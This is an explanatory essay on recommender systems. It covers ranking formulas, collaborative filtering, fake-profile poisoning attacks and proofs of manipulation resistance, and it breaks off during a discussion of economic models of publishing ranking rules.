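# Transparency, personalisation and resistance to manipulation in recommender systems

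## How recommenders work, and what can be manipulated

A recommender system is software that selects or orders items for a user, such as posts in a social media feed, products in an online shop, search results, or the products and sources that an AI assistant suggests. Amazon launched the first large and widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies made recommenders central to their products only in the 2010s (Arvind Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

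People want recommender systems to be personalised, transparent and resistant to manipulation. Personalisation is the degree to which what one person sees depends on data about that person. Transparency is disclosure of how a system works or what it does, whether to users, the public, vetted researchers or regulators. Manipulation can come from outsiders who feed the system false input, or from anyone who uses the system to get around people's judgement. Whether one system can offer all three qualities depends a good deal on how it works.

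### One recommendation, step by step

When someone opens an app, the platform may hold billions of posts and has to fill the screen without a noticeable delay, so it cannot evaluate every post for every person. It starts with candidate generation, a quick and rough selection that narrows the posts to a few hundred. Depending on the platform, these candidates come mostly from accounts the person follows or from the whole catalogue.

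A statistical model then estimates whether the user would like each candidate, reply to it, watch it to the end or hide it. Platforms treat these recorded actions, usually called engagement signals, as evidence of interest. Engagement gives a company feedback on every post it shows. The company may care more about revenue or about whether its users will still be content next year, but it has no good way to trace either to a single post.

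The next step turns several predictions into one number. The social network X (2026), in the description that accompanies its published code, gives the rule as a weighted sum:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions such as likes and reposts have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

An invented example shows how the weights can change the ranking. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. The model gives post A a 10% chance of a like from this user, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so A scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B has a 4% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 0.2% of a report, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. B ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. If the company cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 2, A scores 0.07 and B scores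 zero, so A ranks higher even though neither the user nor the posts have changed.

Finally the software sorts the candidates by score and makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one prolific author from filling the screen.

In a formula of this kind, most of the personalisation comes from the predicted probabilities, which differ from user to user. People at the company set the weights by hand. In 2018 Facebook adopted a score called "meaningful social interactions". It counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like, according to internal documents that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on. Two years later the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Anyone who wanted reach on Facebook and knew or guessed those numbers had a reason to write posts that would start arguments in the comments.

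### Predicting from other people's behaviour

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the recorded behaviour of other users, the oldest source of such predictions that still matters. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) applied it to netnews, the discussion groups of the early internet. Readers rated articles, and servers used the ratings to predict scores for other readers, assuming that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again.

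The nearest-neighbour form of the method applies that assumption directly. It finds the users (or items) most similar to the one in question and interpolates the missing rating from their ratings (Bell and Koren, *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering*). Suppose a shop has five customers and four products, rated from 1 to 5. Ana has not rated the blender, and the shop wants to know whether to recommend it to her. The last column adds up the gaps between each customer's ratings and Ana's on the three products she has rated.

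| | Kettle | Lamp | Radio | Blender | Distance from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 2 | 4 | ? | – |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Chloe | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dev | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Ella | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| *Fake profile* | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Without the last row, Ana's two nearest neighbours are Ben and Chloe, who gave the blender 2 and 1, so the predicted rating is 1.5 and the shop does not recommend it. Then the blender's maker opens an account, copies Ana's tastes and gives the blender a 5. An account created to distort recommendations is a fake profile, also called a shill or sybil in the research literature. This one becomes Ana's closest neighbour and pushes Chloe out of the top two, so the predicted rating rises to 3.5, the average of 5 and 2.

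The size of the jump depends on the shop's choices, such as how many neighbours it uses. With three instead of two, the same fake account raises the prediction only from 2.3 to 2.7. The account is also nine points away from Dev, so in a shop with many customers like Dev, it would never be among their nearest neighbours. The example also assumes that the maker knows a great deal, since he copied Ana's ratings exactly. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that real attackers mostly know little about the training data or the algorithm. But anyone can register with the shop, and in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues trace much of the weakness of collaborative filtering to this openness, because the operator cannot readily tell attackers from ordinary users.

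Matrix factorisation, the other classic form, does without explicit neighbours. It became prominent through a contest that Netflix opened in 2006, when the company released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for better predictions. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, write the predicted rating as a sum of four parts:

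predicted rating = μ + b<sub>u</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>u</sub> · q<sub>i</sub>

Here μ is the mean of all ratings, b<sub>u</sub> is the user's tendency to rate high or low, and b<sub>i</sub> is how far above or below the mean people tend to rate the item. Their example is a viewer named Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above that, and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below the average. The estimate is therefore 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9 stars, which does not yet account for Joe's particular tastes.

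The tastes come in with the last term. Each user and each item has a vector, a short list of numbers (20 to 100 of them, typically), one for each hidden dimension along which films and viewers differ. To get p<sub>u</sub> · q<sub>i</sub> one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. With two dimensions and made-up values, say (0.5, 0.4) for Joe and (−0.2, 1.0) for *Titanic*, the term is −0.10 + 0.40 = 0.30, and the prediction rises to 4.2 stars. Nobody has to tell the system what the dimensions mean. It finds whatever numbers best reproduce the known ratings, by minimising

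Σ (r<sub>ui</sub> − μ − b<sub>u</sub> − b<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>u</sub> · q<sub>i</sub>)² + λ (‖p<sub>u</sub>‖² + ‖q<sub>i</sub>‖² + b<sub>u</sub>² + b<sub>i</sub>²)

where r<sub>ui</sub> is the rating that user u actually gave to item i and the sum runs over all such ratings. The part after λ penalises large numbers, so that the model does not simply memorise its data.

A fake rating counts in this sum just as an honest one does, and it can change predictions in two ways. If fake accounts rate an item highly, the fitting procedure raises b<sub>i</sub>, which raises the item's predicted rating for everybody. The procedure also moves the item's vector q<sub>i</sub> towards the vectors of those accounts, which raises the prediction for real users whose vectors point the same way and lowers it for users whose vectors point the opposite way. So an attacker who can imitate a particular group can,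 in principle, target that group. Koren and colleagues expected that some users would try to tilt ratings, and they proposed attaching a confidence value to each rating so that doubtful ones count for less.

Today's feeds use far more data than star ratings. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates records on more than half a million videos. Many platforms use such records to place users and posts as points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where posts closer to a user are more likely to interest them. The underlying idea is still that similar people will react similarly to similar things. It works better for crowds than for individuals. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts.

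### Two things called manipulation

The blender's maker manipulated the system by giving a recommender false input so that it would recommend what he wanted. Researchers call it poisoning when false input corrupts the data a recommender learns from, which is usually done with fake profiles. A creator can game a ranking rule without fake accounts, by changing real behaviour or content to score better under the rule without offering what it is meant to reward. YouTube once ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and creators responded with lurid thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to ranking by expected viewing time.

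Manipulation of users means steering people's choices or beliefs, by or through a recommender, in ways that bypass their judgement or exploit its weaknesses. Suppose a betting app learns from its records that a customer bets recklessly after midnight on days when he has lost money, and it sends him its most tempting offers at those times. The customer is being manipulated, even though the predictions are accurate, the inputs are honest and the recommender is doing exactly what its operator built it to do.

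A seller of worthless diet pills can do both at once. She creates accounts that browse and rate the way people anxious about their weight do, and uses them to praise the pills. Collaborative filtering then recommends the pills to real people with the same anxieties, much as the fake profile reached Ana and missed Dev. Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks that degrade a whole system from attacks that promote or demote chosen items, sometimes only within chosen groups of users. The diet-pill scheme is the second kind. Here the seller manipulates the platform and uses it to reach her targets, whereas in the betting case the platform itself is at fault. This difference matters for any argument about openness, because telling people how the recommender works might help the gambler protect himself but might equally help the pill seller target vulnerable people.

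In *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems*, Schelenz, Segal and Gal (2020) assume that personalised recommendations are meant to influence users' decisions. They consider this influence manipulation, rather than ordinary persuasion, when it is hidden and subtle, perhaps even working against goals users have expressed, and so subverts users' ability to decide.

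It is disputed where manipulation begins, partly because an influence can have some of the marks in that account without the others. Hiddenness alone is too broad a test, since hardly anyone can see how a search engine orders its results, yet most searchers get what they asked for. It is also too narrow, because the betting app could announce its midnight policy in plain words and the offers would still work. The person's own goals may be a better test, but a recommender has to infer them mainly from behaviour, which is an unreliable guide. A viewer may swipe past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and linger on an angry video that she later regrets watching. Even an honest explanation can serve as a sales technique. Narayanan mentions in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that Netflix and Spotify found recommendations more persuasive when they came with a reason.

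### Four kinds of disclosure

Transparency is just as hard to define. Schelenz and colleagues define it as a user-centred practice in which users should receive understandable information about why a system produced a given result. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) use the term much more broadly in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, to include documentation, data, code and research. For questions about manipulation, it helps to sort disclosures by what is released and to whom.

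The most familiar form of transparency is giving users reasons for what they see, such as Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?" or a list of the interests a platform has inferred about them. Counterfactual explanations also name the past actions without which an item would not have appeared, as in "you would not see this tent if you had not watched two videos about hiking". Ge, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, consider these especially open to abuse, because they show which actions change the result, and an attacker with an account may receive them too.

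A company can also publish code or engagement weights. When Twitter, as X was then called, released code in 2023, it left out the trained models and the user data behind them for privacy reasons. It had to publish the engagement weights separately because it did not store them with the code. Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), a commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, concludes that outsiders could not use the code to find out why a given person saw a given tweet. They could learn more from the weights, which showed what actions the platform rewarded. A short table of weights may also be more useful to a manipulator than a large body of code.

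With access to platform data, researchers can answer other questions: how many people saw a post as well as how many reacted to it, what different groups of users see, and how one anonymous person's behaviour changes over months. This access conflicts with privacy. Platforms can add random noise to protect individuals, but that makes earlier studies harder to repeat. Stray and colleagues also stress that many of the pressing questions are about cause and effect, which data alone cannot settle. To answer those, researchers would have to run experiments on the platform itself.

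Reports to regulators, including those by independent auditors, can draw on internal code and settings that the public never sees. Stray and colleagues argue that good audits could supply most of the benefits of open code and data without making either public. If so, such reports give manipulators much less useful information than a published formula does, but everyone else has to trust the auditor.

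### The four claims, and what could test them

Four claims connect these goods and set them against each other:

- Fitting a recommender more closely to the person makes manipulation easier.
- Disclosure gives manipulators something to exploit.
- The safeguards against manipulation can themselves be attacked.
- Designers must therefore give up some of one good to get another.

The claim about personalisation concerns manipulation of the system in the blender example and manipulation of people in the betting app example. For manipulation of the system, a mathematical proof can establish how far a given number of fake ratings could move the predictions of any recommender that meets stated conditions, though someone still has to check whether a real shop's recommender meets them. In attack experiments, which are closer to practice, researchers add fake profiles to recorded ratings, retrain the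 model and measure how its predictions change. Success shows that the attack works on that model and data, but a live platform may have detectors, or costs of opening accounts, that the experiment left out. Testing whether close personalisation makes people easier to steer requires studies of people, ideally with participants randomly assigned to personalised and unpersonalised versions. Even then, a short session with invented stakes may be a poor guide to years of daily use.

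The sources disagree about disclosure. Stray and colleagues accept that open code might help bad actors work out how to manipulate a system. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute commentary, accepts the risk but denies that it is in principle an argument against transparency, since platforms can detect gaming and adjust their algorithms to resist it. Economists can model this dispute by treating creators, users and the platform as parties with costs and aims, and deriving how each would respond if the ranking rule became public. Their conclusions depend on the costs and aims they assume. Researchers can then check whether behaviour on deployed platforms did change after a disclosure, but it is hard to isolate the effect of the disclosure because platforms change many things at once and what appears in a feed depends on both the software and its users. Findings also need to be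 tied to the kind of disclosure studied, since evidence that published weights invite gaming would tell us little about confidential audits.

Safeguards, the components meant to limit harm or abuse, include fake-profile detectors, report buttons and crowdsourced fact-checks. Some fact-checking systems use bridging, which favours fact-checks approved by people who usually disagree with one another. One working attack is enough to show that a safeguard can be attacked, and a well-documented case report may provide that evidence. However, the report doesn't show how often such attacks happen or whether the safeguard still prevents more harm than it lets in. Regulators can sometimes learn more because they can compel companies to hand over internal documents, but they investigate particular companies for particular breaches of law and have no reason to pick a representative sample.

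The last claim is much harder to establish than the others, and its weakest part is the inference marked by "therefore". Even if personalisation, disclosure and safeguards each create an opening for manipulators, a designer may be able to close those openings while giving up little, for example by using more neighbours or by giving auditors information that the public does not get. Showing that designers *must* give something up would require a proof that covers every available design, or at least strong evidence that nobody can improve one good without losing some of another. A single system that did better on one good and no worse on the rest would show that the design it replaced had made an unnecessary sacrifice.

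## What proofs say about personalisation and fake ratings

Experiments can only test ways of manipulating a recommender that somebody has already thought of, but a proof can cover all possible ways. Several computer scientists have found such proofs since the 2000s. Their results show that, for fake ratings, it is partly wrong to claim that closer personalisation makes manipulation easier.

### A budget for distortion

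In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) consider a recommender that learns from a set of rating profiles, a fraction r of which are fake. A real user starts with no ratings and adds them one at a time. Before each rating, the recommender assigns a probability to every score the user might give. Yan and Van Roy ask how much this prediction differs from the one the same recommender would have made from the honest profiles alone.

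To measure the gap they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln( p(s) / q(s) )

Here p is the honest prediction, q is the corrupted one, and the sum runs over the possible scores s. The divergence is zero when the two agree and large when scores that are likely under p are very unlikely under q. Distortion is the expected divergence, averaged over the user's first n ratings.

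The theorem applies to recommenders that Yan and Van Roy call linear. A recommender of this kind learns a probability for every complete list of ratings that a person might hold. Trained on two batches of profiles together, it ends up with the weighted average of what it would have learned from each batch alone. For honest and fake profiles this means

P = (1 − r) P<sub>honest</sub> + r P<sub>fake</sub>

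and the theorem is

average distortion ≤ (1/n) ln( 1 / (1 − r) )

The proof starts from the fact that P is never smaller than (1 − r) P<sub>honest</sub>, because r P<sub>fake</sub> cannot be negative. The ratio P<sub>honest</sub>/P therefore never exceeds 1/(1 − r). The divergence between the two distributions is an average of logarithms of that ratio, so it cannot exceed ln(1/(1 − r)). The chain rule splits this divergence into a sum of the expected divergences of the one-at-a-time predictions. None of these is negative, so the first n add up to at most ln(1/(1 − r)). Dividing by n gives the bound.

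Manipulators can cause only a limited total distortion for each user, about 0.11 if a tenth of the profiles are fake and 0.69 if half are. This limit doesn't grow as the user rates more items, so the distortion they can cause per rating falls on average.

An invented example shows how a user's own ratings can help a recommender resist fake profiles. Half the profiles are fake, and each item gets a like from 80% of the honest profiles and 20% of the fake ones, independently of other items. For a new user's first item, the recommender predicts a 50% chance of a like, where honest data would have given 80%. If she likes it, honest profiles become four times as likely as fake ones to describe her, and the prediction for her next item rises to 68%. It reaches 76% after a second like and 79% after a third. A shop that showed everybody the same average would keep predicting 50%. The personalised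 recommender is harder to manipulate in this example because each like she gives increases the weight on honest profiles.

Divergence is an awkward unit, so Yan and Van Roy translate it. If ratings are simply likes and dislikes, the fall in the share of correct predictions is at most

√( (1/2n) ln( 1 / (1 − r) ) )

Suppose a recommender is right 80% of the time without manipulation, and 10% of the ratings are fake. To limit the fall in accuracy to five percentage points, n has to be about ln(1/0.9) / (2 × 0.05²) = 0.105/0.005, or 21. A shop could therefore keep its accuracy at 75% or better by asking each new user to rate 21 products before it recommends anything.

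The same calculation gives 0.693/0.005, or about 139 products, for 50% fake ratings and about 460 for 90%. The number grows slowly, given that fakes outnumber honest profiles nine to one at 90%, but few shoppers would rate 139 products to get their first suggestion. A video app that records every viewing could collect that many signals in a few days, although a viewing is a much less certain sign of taste than a rating.

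### Why nearest neighbours lack the guarantee

Nearest-neighbour methods also personalise, but the theorem does not cover them. Yan and Van Roy show this with a simple shop in which all honest customers agree that odd-numbered products are good and even-numbered ones are bad. The products come in pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), and there is one honest profile for each possible combination of rated and skipped pairs.

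For each honest profile the manipulators add one fake. It repeats all of that profile's ratings and fills the gaps with the opposite of the truth. Now an honest newcomer has rated the first few pairs and the shop predicts her rating of the next odd-numbered product. Three equally large groups of profiles match her perfectly:

- honest profiles that include the next pair, which rate the product correctly;
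- the fakes made from those profiles, which rate it correctly too;
- fakes made from honest profiles that skipped the next pair, which rate it wrongly.

The honest profiles behind the last group drop out because they have no rating to contribute. The prediction is 2/3 where it should be 1, and it will be 2/3 again at every later odd-numbered product. Each further rating removes honest and fake neighbours in equal proportion, so a longer user history never helps the recommender tell them apart. The root-mean-square error caused by the fakes stays at 1/(3√2), or about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With half the profiles fake, a linear recommender is guaranteed to have a smaller error than this from the seventh rating on.

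As Yan and Van Roy acknowledge, someone could design a nearest-neighbour method that resists this attack, but it would be hard to know whether it also resists other attacks.

They also ran a test on real ratings, using 5,000 users and 500 films from the data Netflix had released for its contest. They used 4,000 of the users as the honest profiles and kept the other 1,000 for testing. They added enough fake profiles to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. Each fake profile gave the highest rating to the same 250 films and rated the rest at random, in the same proportions as the real ratings.

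This attack was tested on a ten-nearest-neighbour method and two probabilistic methods, kernel density estimation and naive Bayes. Kernel density estimation is linear and treats every stored profile as evidence for all rating lists similar to it. Naive Bayes sorts users into types and, under certain assumptions, comes close to linear behaviour as data accumulate. Over histories of up to 40 ratings, the two probabilistic methods stayed below the theoretical bound, while the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it. On clean data, for users with long histories, naive Bayes made the smallest prediction errors and the nearest-neighbour method made the largest.

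That last result bears on the claim that designers must trade one benefit for another, because here a shop could have gained both accuracy and robustness by switching methods. However, none of the three methods was competitive with Netflix's own system, which the researchers had not tried to match. The attack was also odd, because few vendors want to promote half a catalogue.

### Making raters earn their influence

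*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes an algorithm that sits on top of an ordinary recommender and limits how far each rater can move the predictions for a given user, the target. A rater gains influence by making those predictions more accurate.

They call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities cannot do more than c of immediate damage, summed over all items. Damage is the increase in prediction error that the attacker's ratings cause. The Influence Limiter achieves this by giving every rater a starting allowance of c/n and then repeating the same steps for each item:

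1. Work out how far the rater's opinion would move the prediction for the target.
2. Shrink the move until the harm it could do is no larger than the rater's allowance.
3. When the target rates the item, add to the allowance if the move reduced the error, and subtract if it increased it.

In an invented example, c is 1 and n is 100, so each rater starts with an allowance of 0.01. Error is the squared difference between the predicted chance of a like and the outcome (1 for a like, 0 for a dislike). The target is Tom, and the rater is Rosa, who knows his tastes. Without her, the prediction for each item is 0.50, and her opinion would raise it to 0.80. If Tom then disliked the item, the error would rise from 0.25 to 0.64. This increase of 0.39 far exceeds her allowance, so the limiter caps the first prediction at 0.51. Suppose Tom likes every item she recommends.

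| Item | Rosa's allowance | Prediction with her limited influence | Credit she earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.51 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.52 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.54 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.57 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.140 | 0.62 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0.249 | 0.71 | 0.164 |
| 7 | 0.413 | 0.80 | 0.210 |

By the seventh item, Rosa's ratings have full influence. A fake account that starts by praising junk loses its 0.01 on the first item and has no influence left. A hundred such accounts can together do at most 1 unit of damage, as much as a single prediction that is completely certain and completely wrong. An account that first builds up credit with honest ratings and then lies still can't do more than 0.01 of net damage.

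The drawback of this protection for Tom was that the recommender mostly ignored Rosa on the first six items, even though she was right about them. Preparing for more attackers makes the wait longer, but not by much, because her allowance nearly doubles with each good rating. She needs six correct ratings to reach full influence if n is 100, and 13 if n is 10,000. In general, an (n, c)-robust Influence Limiter discards at most on the order of log(n/c) of information from each genuine rater.

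### No defence against unlimited identities

Even a cleverer algorithm cannot both resist manipulation and guarantee Rosa her say at once. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) summarise their proof that, in the worst case, any (n, c)-robust recommender must discard information of the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater. The upper and lower limits on this loss differ only by a constant factor.

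The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Someone guessing between "like" and "dislike" has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. If an attacker opens 1,000 accounts that all guess, about one of them will have a perfect record after ten items, and its ratings will be indistinguishable from those of a well-informed rater such as Rosa. With a million accounts, it takes twenty items to rule out the lucky guessers. A recommender that has to limit the guessers must therefore limit Rosa for about as long.

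If the attacker can open accounts without limit, the wait never ends, and the recommender has to ignore genuine raters altogether. Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake identities. Their proof justifies the word "must" because it covers every algorithm that could satisfy their definition. The proof doesn't cover systems that use only the user's own history and product descriptions, rather than other people's ratings, but those systems lose the benefit of collaborative filtering.

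Yan and Van Roy's bound is consistent with this. As the fake share r approaches 100%, ln(1/(1 − r)) grows without limit, and so does the number of ratings a user needs. With F fake and H honest profiles, that logarithm equals ln(1 + F/H), so here too the number of ratings needed rises with the logarithm of the number of fakes.

Operators can instead make it harder to rate under many identities, for instance by asking for a credit card or by learning only from purchases. Yan and Van Roy point out that demanding proof of identity on a free service would intrude on privacy and drive users away, and that purchase records leave out plentiful data such as page views. A platform that wants both open registration and ratings from strangers has to accept some exposure to manipulation.

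### Who is protected, and who pays

The results broadly agree on one point, that people whose tastes the system already knows well are in the best position. Newcomers are easier to mislead because they have given the system little evidence to outweigh the fake ratings, and new raters lose influence because nobody can yet tell them from fake ones.

Personalisation also slows how quickly raters earn trust under the Influence Limiter. Rosa earns her allowance from Tom's reactions, and if the recommender treats every user as a separate target, she has to prove herself again to each one. The algorithm can also treat a group of users who receive identical recommendations as one target. Rosa would then earn trust faster, but everyone in the group would get the same list. Resnick and Sami leave open how to combine evidence from several targets safely.

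The guarantees concern totals or averages, but a manipulator usually cares about one product. Suppose half the profiles are fake and match honest tastes on everything except one lamp, which they all praise. A user's other ratings then don't help determine which half to believe. If honest data give the lamp a 20% chance of a like, a linear recommender predicts 60%, however many other items the user has rated. The bound still holds, because one bad prediction among 139 good ones hardly affects the average. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that their results do not protect any particular product. They chose an average because the number of manipulators and their aims are unknown. Earlier work had bounded the damage to a single product, but only for a nearest-neighbour method and assuming that every user rates everything.

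The Influence Limiter has the same gap. In the run above, a fake rater could have rated six items as Rosa did, then used the credit to promote a bad product as the seventh. Tom would be no worse off overall, since the six good predictions had already helped him. But the honest seller whose product lost its place to the bad one would get nothing to make up for the loss.

The limiter also doesn't count delayed harm. It measures a rating's effect on the current prediction, but an attacker may rate an item to change how the system interprets later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a more serious threat in recommenders than in the prediction markets that inspired their method, because recommenders often use well-known algorithms whose response an attacker can work out in advance. They also list selection bias as a problem. If fake accounts give a good film low ratings, Tom may never watch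 it, and then there is no error to count against them.

Yan and Van Roy also assume that their hypothetical user rates items as the honest data predict, which matters for personalisation. Someone with tastes that no honest profile shares may fit the fake profiles better than the real ones, and a long rating history could then increase the weight given to the fake profiles. The theorem gives no estimate of how often this happens.

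### Guarantees for people who disagree

For people with unusual tastes, sincere ratings can be about as misleading as fake ones. Someone who loves horror films, for example, is misled by the ratings of people who hate them. A defence that looks for one honest majority would serve that majority and treat everyone else's ratings as noise.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proves a guarantee for honest users without having to identify them. In its model, the system repeatedly offers a user some resource, such as a film or a seller, and the user accepts or declines. Accepting brings a payoff between −1 and 1, and declining brings 0. For any group of honest users, the theorem limits how far their payoff can fall short of what they would have received if they had known from the start which resources were worthwhile for them. This limit holds for every such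 group at once, so horror fans and horror haters both have a guarantee, even when malicious users greatly outnumber everyone else.

In Christiano's 2014 version of the paper, the system keeps a table of the probability that it will let each pair of participants interact. All the probabilities start at 1, and after each round a learning algorithm adjusts them slightly based on past payoffs. If a group is doing much worse than its ideal, then a simple change, more trust inside the group and less outside it, would have raised its payoffs. Since the algorithm's adjustments are nearly as good as the best available change of this type, no group can stay far below its ideal for long.

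If there are N participants and each has had k opportunities on average, the total shortfall is at most of the order of N × k<sup>2/3</sup>. Each malicious user therefore adds a shortfall of order k<sup>2/3</sup>, which the honest users share. The shortfall shrinks over time as a fraction of all opportunities, but no protocol can reduce the amount per malicious user below the order of k<sup>1/2</sup>.

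Closer personalisation makes the guarantee slower to take effect. A smaller group can have an ideal that suits its members better, but it has fewer people to share the burden. If the group makes up a share α of all participants and each person has k opportunities, the shortfall per member per opportunity is of the order of 1/(α k<sup>1/3</sup>). A group one tenth as large therefore needs a thousand times as many opportunities per person for the same guarantee. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the system may do much better in practice, but by this measure fans of an obscure genre are harder to protect than fans of a popular one.

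The protocol is also not ready to run a working feed. It only filters proposals, so it can help a user decide whether to trust a seller but cannot pick the best of a hundred sellers with the same goods. It relies on semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that Christiano concedes is much less efficient than simpler reputation systems. The protocol does not guarantee that honest users gain by following it. Christiano accepts a weaker limit on the damage from each fake identity than earlier work achieved, so that the protocol can cover cases where a user rarely gets advice from the same source twice.

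A later theorem applies to short lists of recommendations, which are closer to what platforms produce. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted to end the cycle in which each new defence provokes a new attack. Their method takes any recommendation algorithm and trains it many times, each time on a small random sample of users. The choices of these small recommenders count as votes, and each person's final list contains the items with the most votes. With 10,000 real users, 10 fake ones and samples of 100, about 90% of the samples contain no fakes, so the fakes can influence only about a tenth of the votes. The researchers can then calculate, for each real user, how many items are certain to stay on the list despite a given number of fake accounts.

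The guarantee covers one person's list and holds whatever algorithm the platform starts with. It weakens as the number of fakes grows. With 100 fakes in the same example, only about 37% of the samples would contain none. Smaller samples would help, but a recommender trained on only 50 people is less likely to have data on anyone who shares the user's rare tastes. And if the method certifies that seven out of ten items will stay, an attacker might still take the other three places, which is enough to promote a single product.

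Christiano observes that many reputation systems are protected only by hiding their algorithms, avoiding high stakes or using side information to spot malicious users, and he compares this to cryptography before it had a theory. Yan and Van Roy's bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate, know the algorithm and have seen every honest rating. An operator whose recommender meets the conditions could therefore publish its method without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee does not protect against creators who read the published rule and change what they make, because it covers only false ratings.

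## What economic models say about publishing the ranking rule

Companies often say they keep their algorithms secret because people might game them. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. Fair Isaac Corporation keeps its credit-scoring formula secret to make it harder to game, and Google keeps modifying its secret search ranking for the same purpose. Some disclosure laws make exceptions for similar reasons.

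The argument for secrecy has four premises:

- People can learn a published rule.
- They can cheaply change what it measures.
- The change does not improve what the rule is meant to reward.
- Secrecy stops them.

Economists and computer scientists have built models that show when these premises hold and what follows when one of them fails.

### Gaming a published threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that people can learn a published rule and examines how much damage they can then do. Its opening example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill their homes with unread books.

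The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant knows the rule and can change his features before Jury sees them, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants her verdict to match what Contestant deserved on his original features. Contestant gets 1 if Jury accepts him and −1 if she rejects him, minus the cost of any changes, so he changes his features only if doing so gets him accepted at a cost below 2. Jury therefore needs a rule that still works after Contestant responds to it.

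In an invented shop, for example, sellers' scores before any gaming are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and good sellers are those who score at least 0.5. Any seller can then add up to 0.2 to her score, for example by padding her product descriptions with popular search terms, which does not improve her products. Adding more than 0.2 would cost her more than a place in the shop is worth.

If the shop publishes a threshold of 0.5, sellers between 0.3 and 0.5 game the rule to get in, so the shop wrongly admits 20% of all sellers. If it publishes a threshold of 0.7, sellers between 0.5 and 0.7 can still reach it, while everyone below 0.5 falls short. The shop then makes no errors, even though everybody knows the rule and many sellers game it. But the sellers between 0.5 and 0.7, two-fifths of the good ones, now have to pay for padding that is no use to anyone.

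Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can find a nearly optimal rule to publish from a moderate number of examples if gaming costs are "separable". In the simplest case, each set of features has a fixed price, and changing from one set to another costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. The best rule is then a threshold on that price. The algorithm takes people whose true quality Jury knows, works out which of them could afford to reach each possible threshold, and picks the threshold with the fewest errors. For arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable.

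The best published rule may also perform poorly. A threshold of 0.7 works in the shop because good and bad sellers can game the rule equally well, so they stay in the right order. Suppose bad sellers can add 0.3, perhaps because they have fewer scruples, while good sellers can still add only 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 then lets in bad sellers from 0.4 upwards, a threshold of 0.8 shuts out good sellers below 0.6, and no threshold gets the error below 10%. If sellers knew nothing about the rule, the shop could set the threshold at 0.5 and make no errors. Hardt and colleagues accept that good performance may sometimes require secrecy.

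They also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers lose a lot by making some changes, since a message without its link to malware no longer serves its purpose. The method beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and an estimate of these losses that was well off. This result is encouraging for spam, where it is fairly clear what the manipulator wants and would lose by changing. A platform may know much less about what a video creator would have to give up to provoke more comments.

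### When people respond by improving

In the shop example, gaming is pure waste. Wang and colleagues instead model a firm whose published rule may lead people to do something useful. The firm hires applicants at a fixed wage and cannot see who is talented, so it relies on two features. One feature, education, is causal. It makes people more productive, and talented applicants can acquire it more easily. The other, such as wearing glasses, is only correlational. Talented applicants are more likely to have it, but it doesn't make them more productive, and anyone can acquire it with almost no effort.

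While the rule is secret, applicants do not know which correlational feature the firm uses. Once the firm publishes the rule, they all acquire the feature and it stops predicting anything. Defenders of secrecy fear this outcome, but the firm may still gain from it. Talented applicants who already stand out have little reason to study, but once they lose that advantage, they have to study to stand out.

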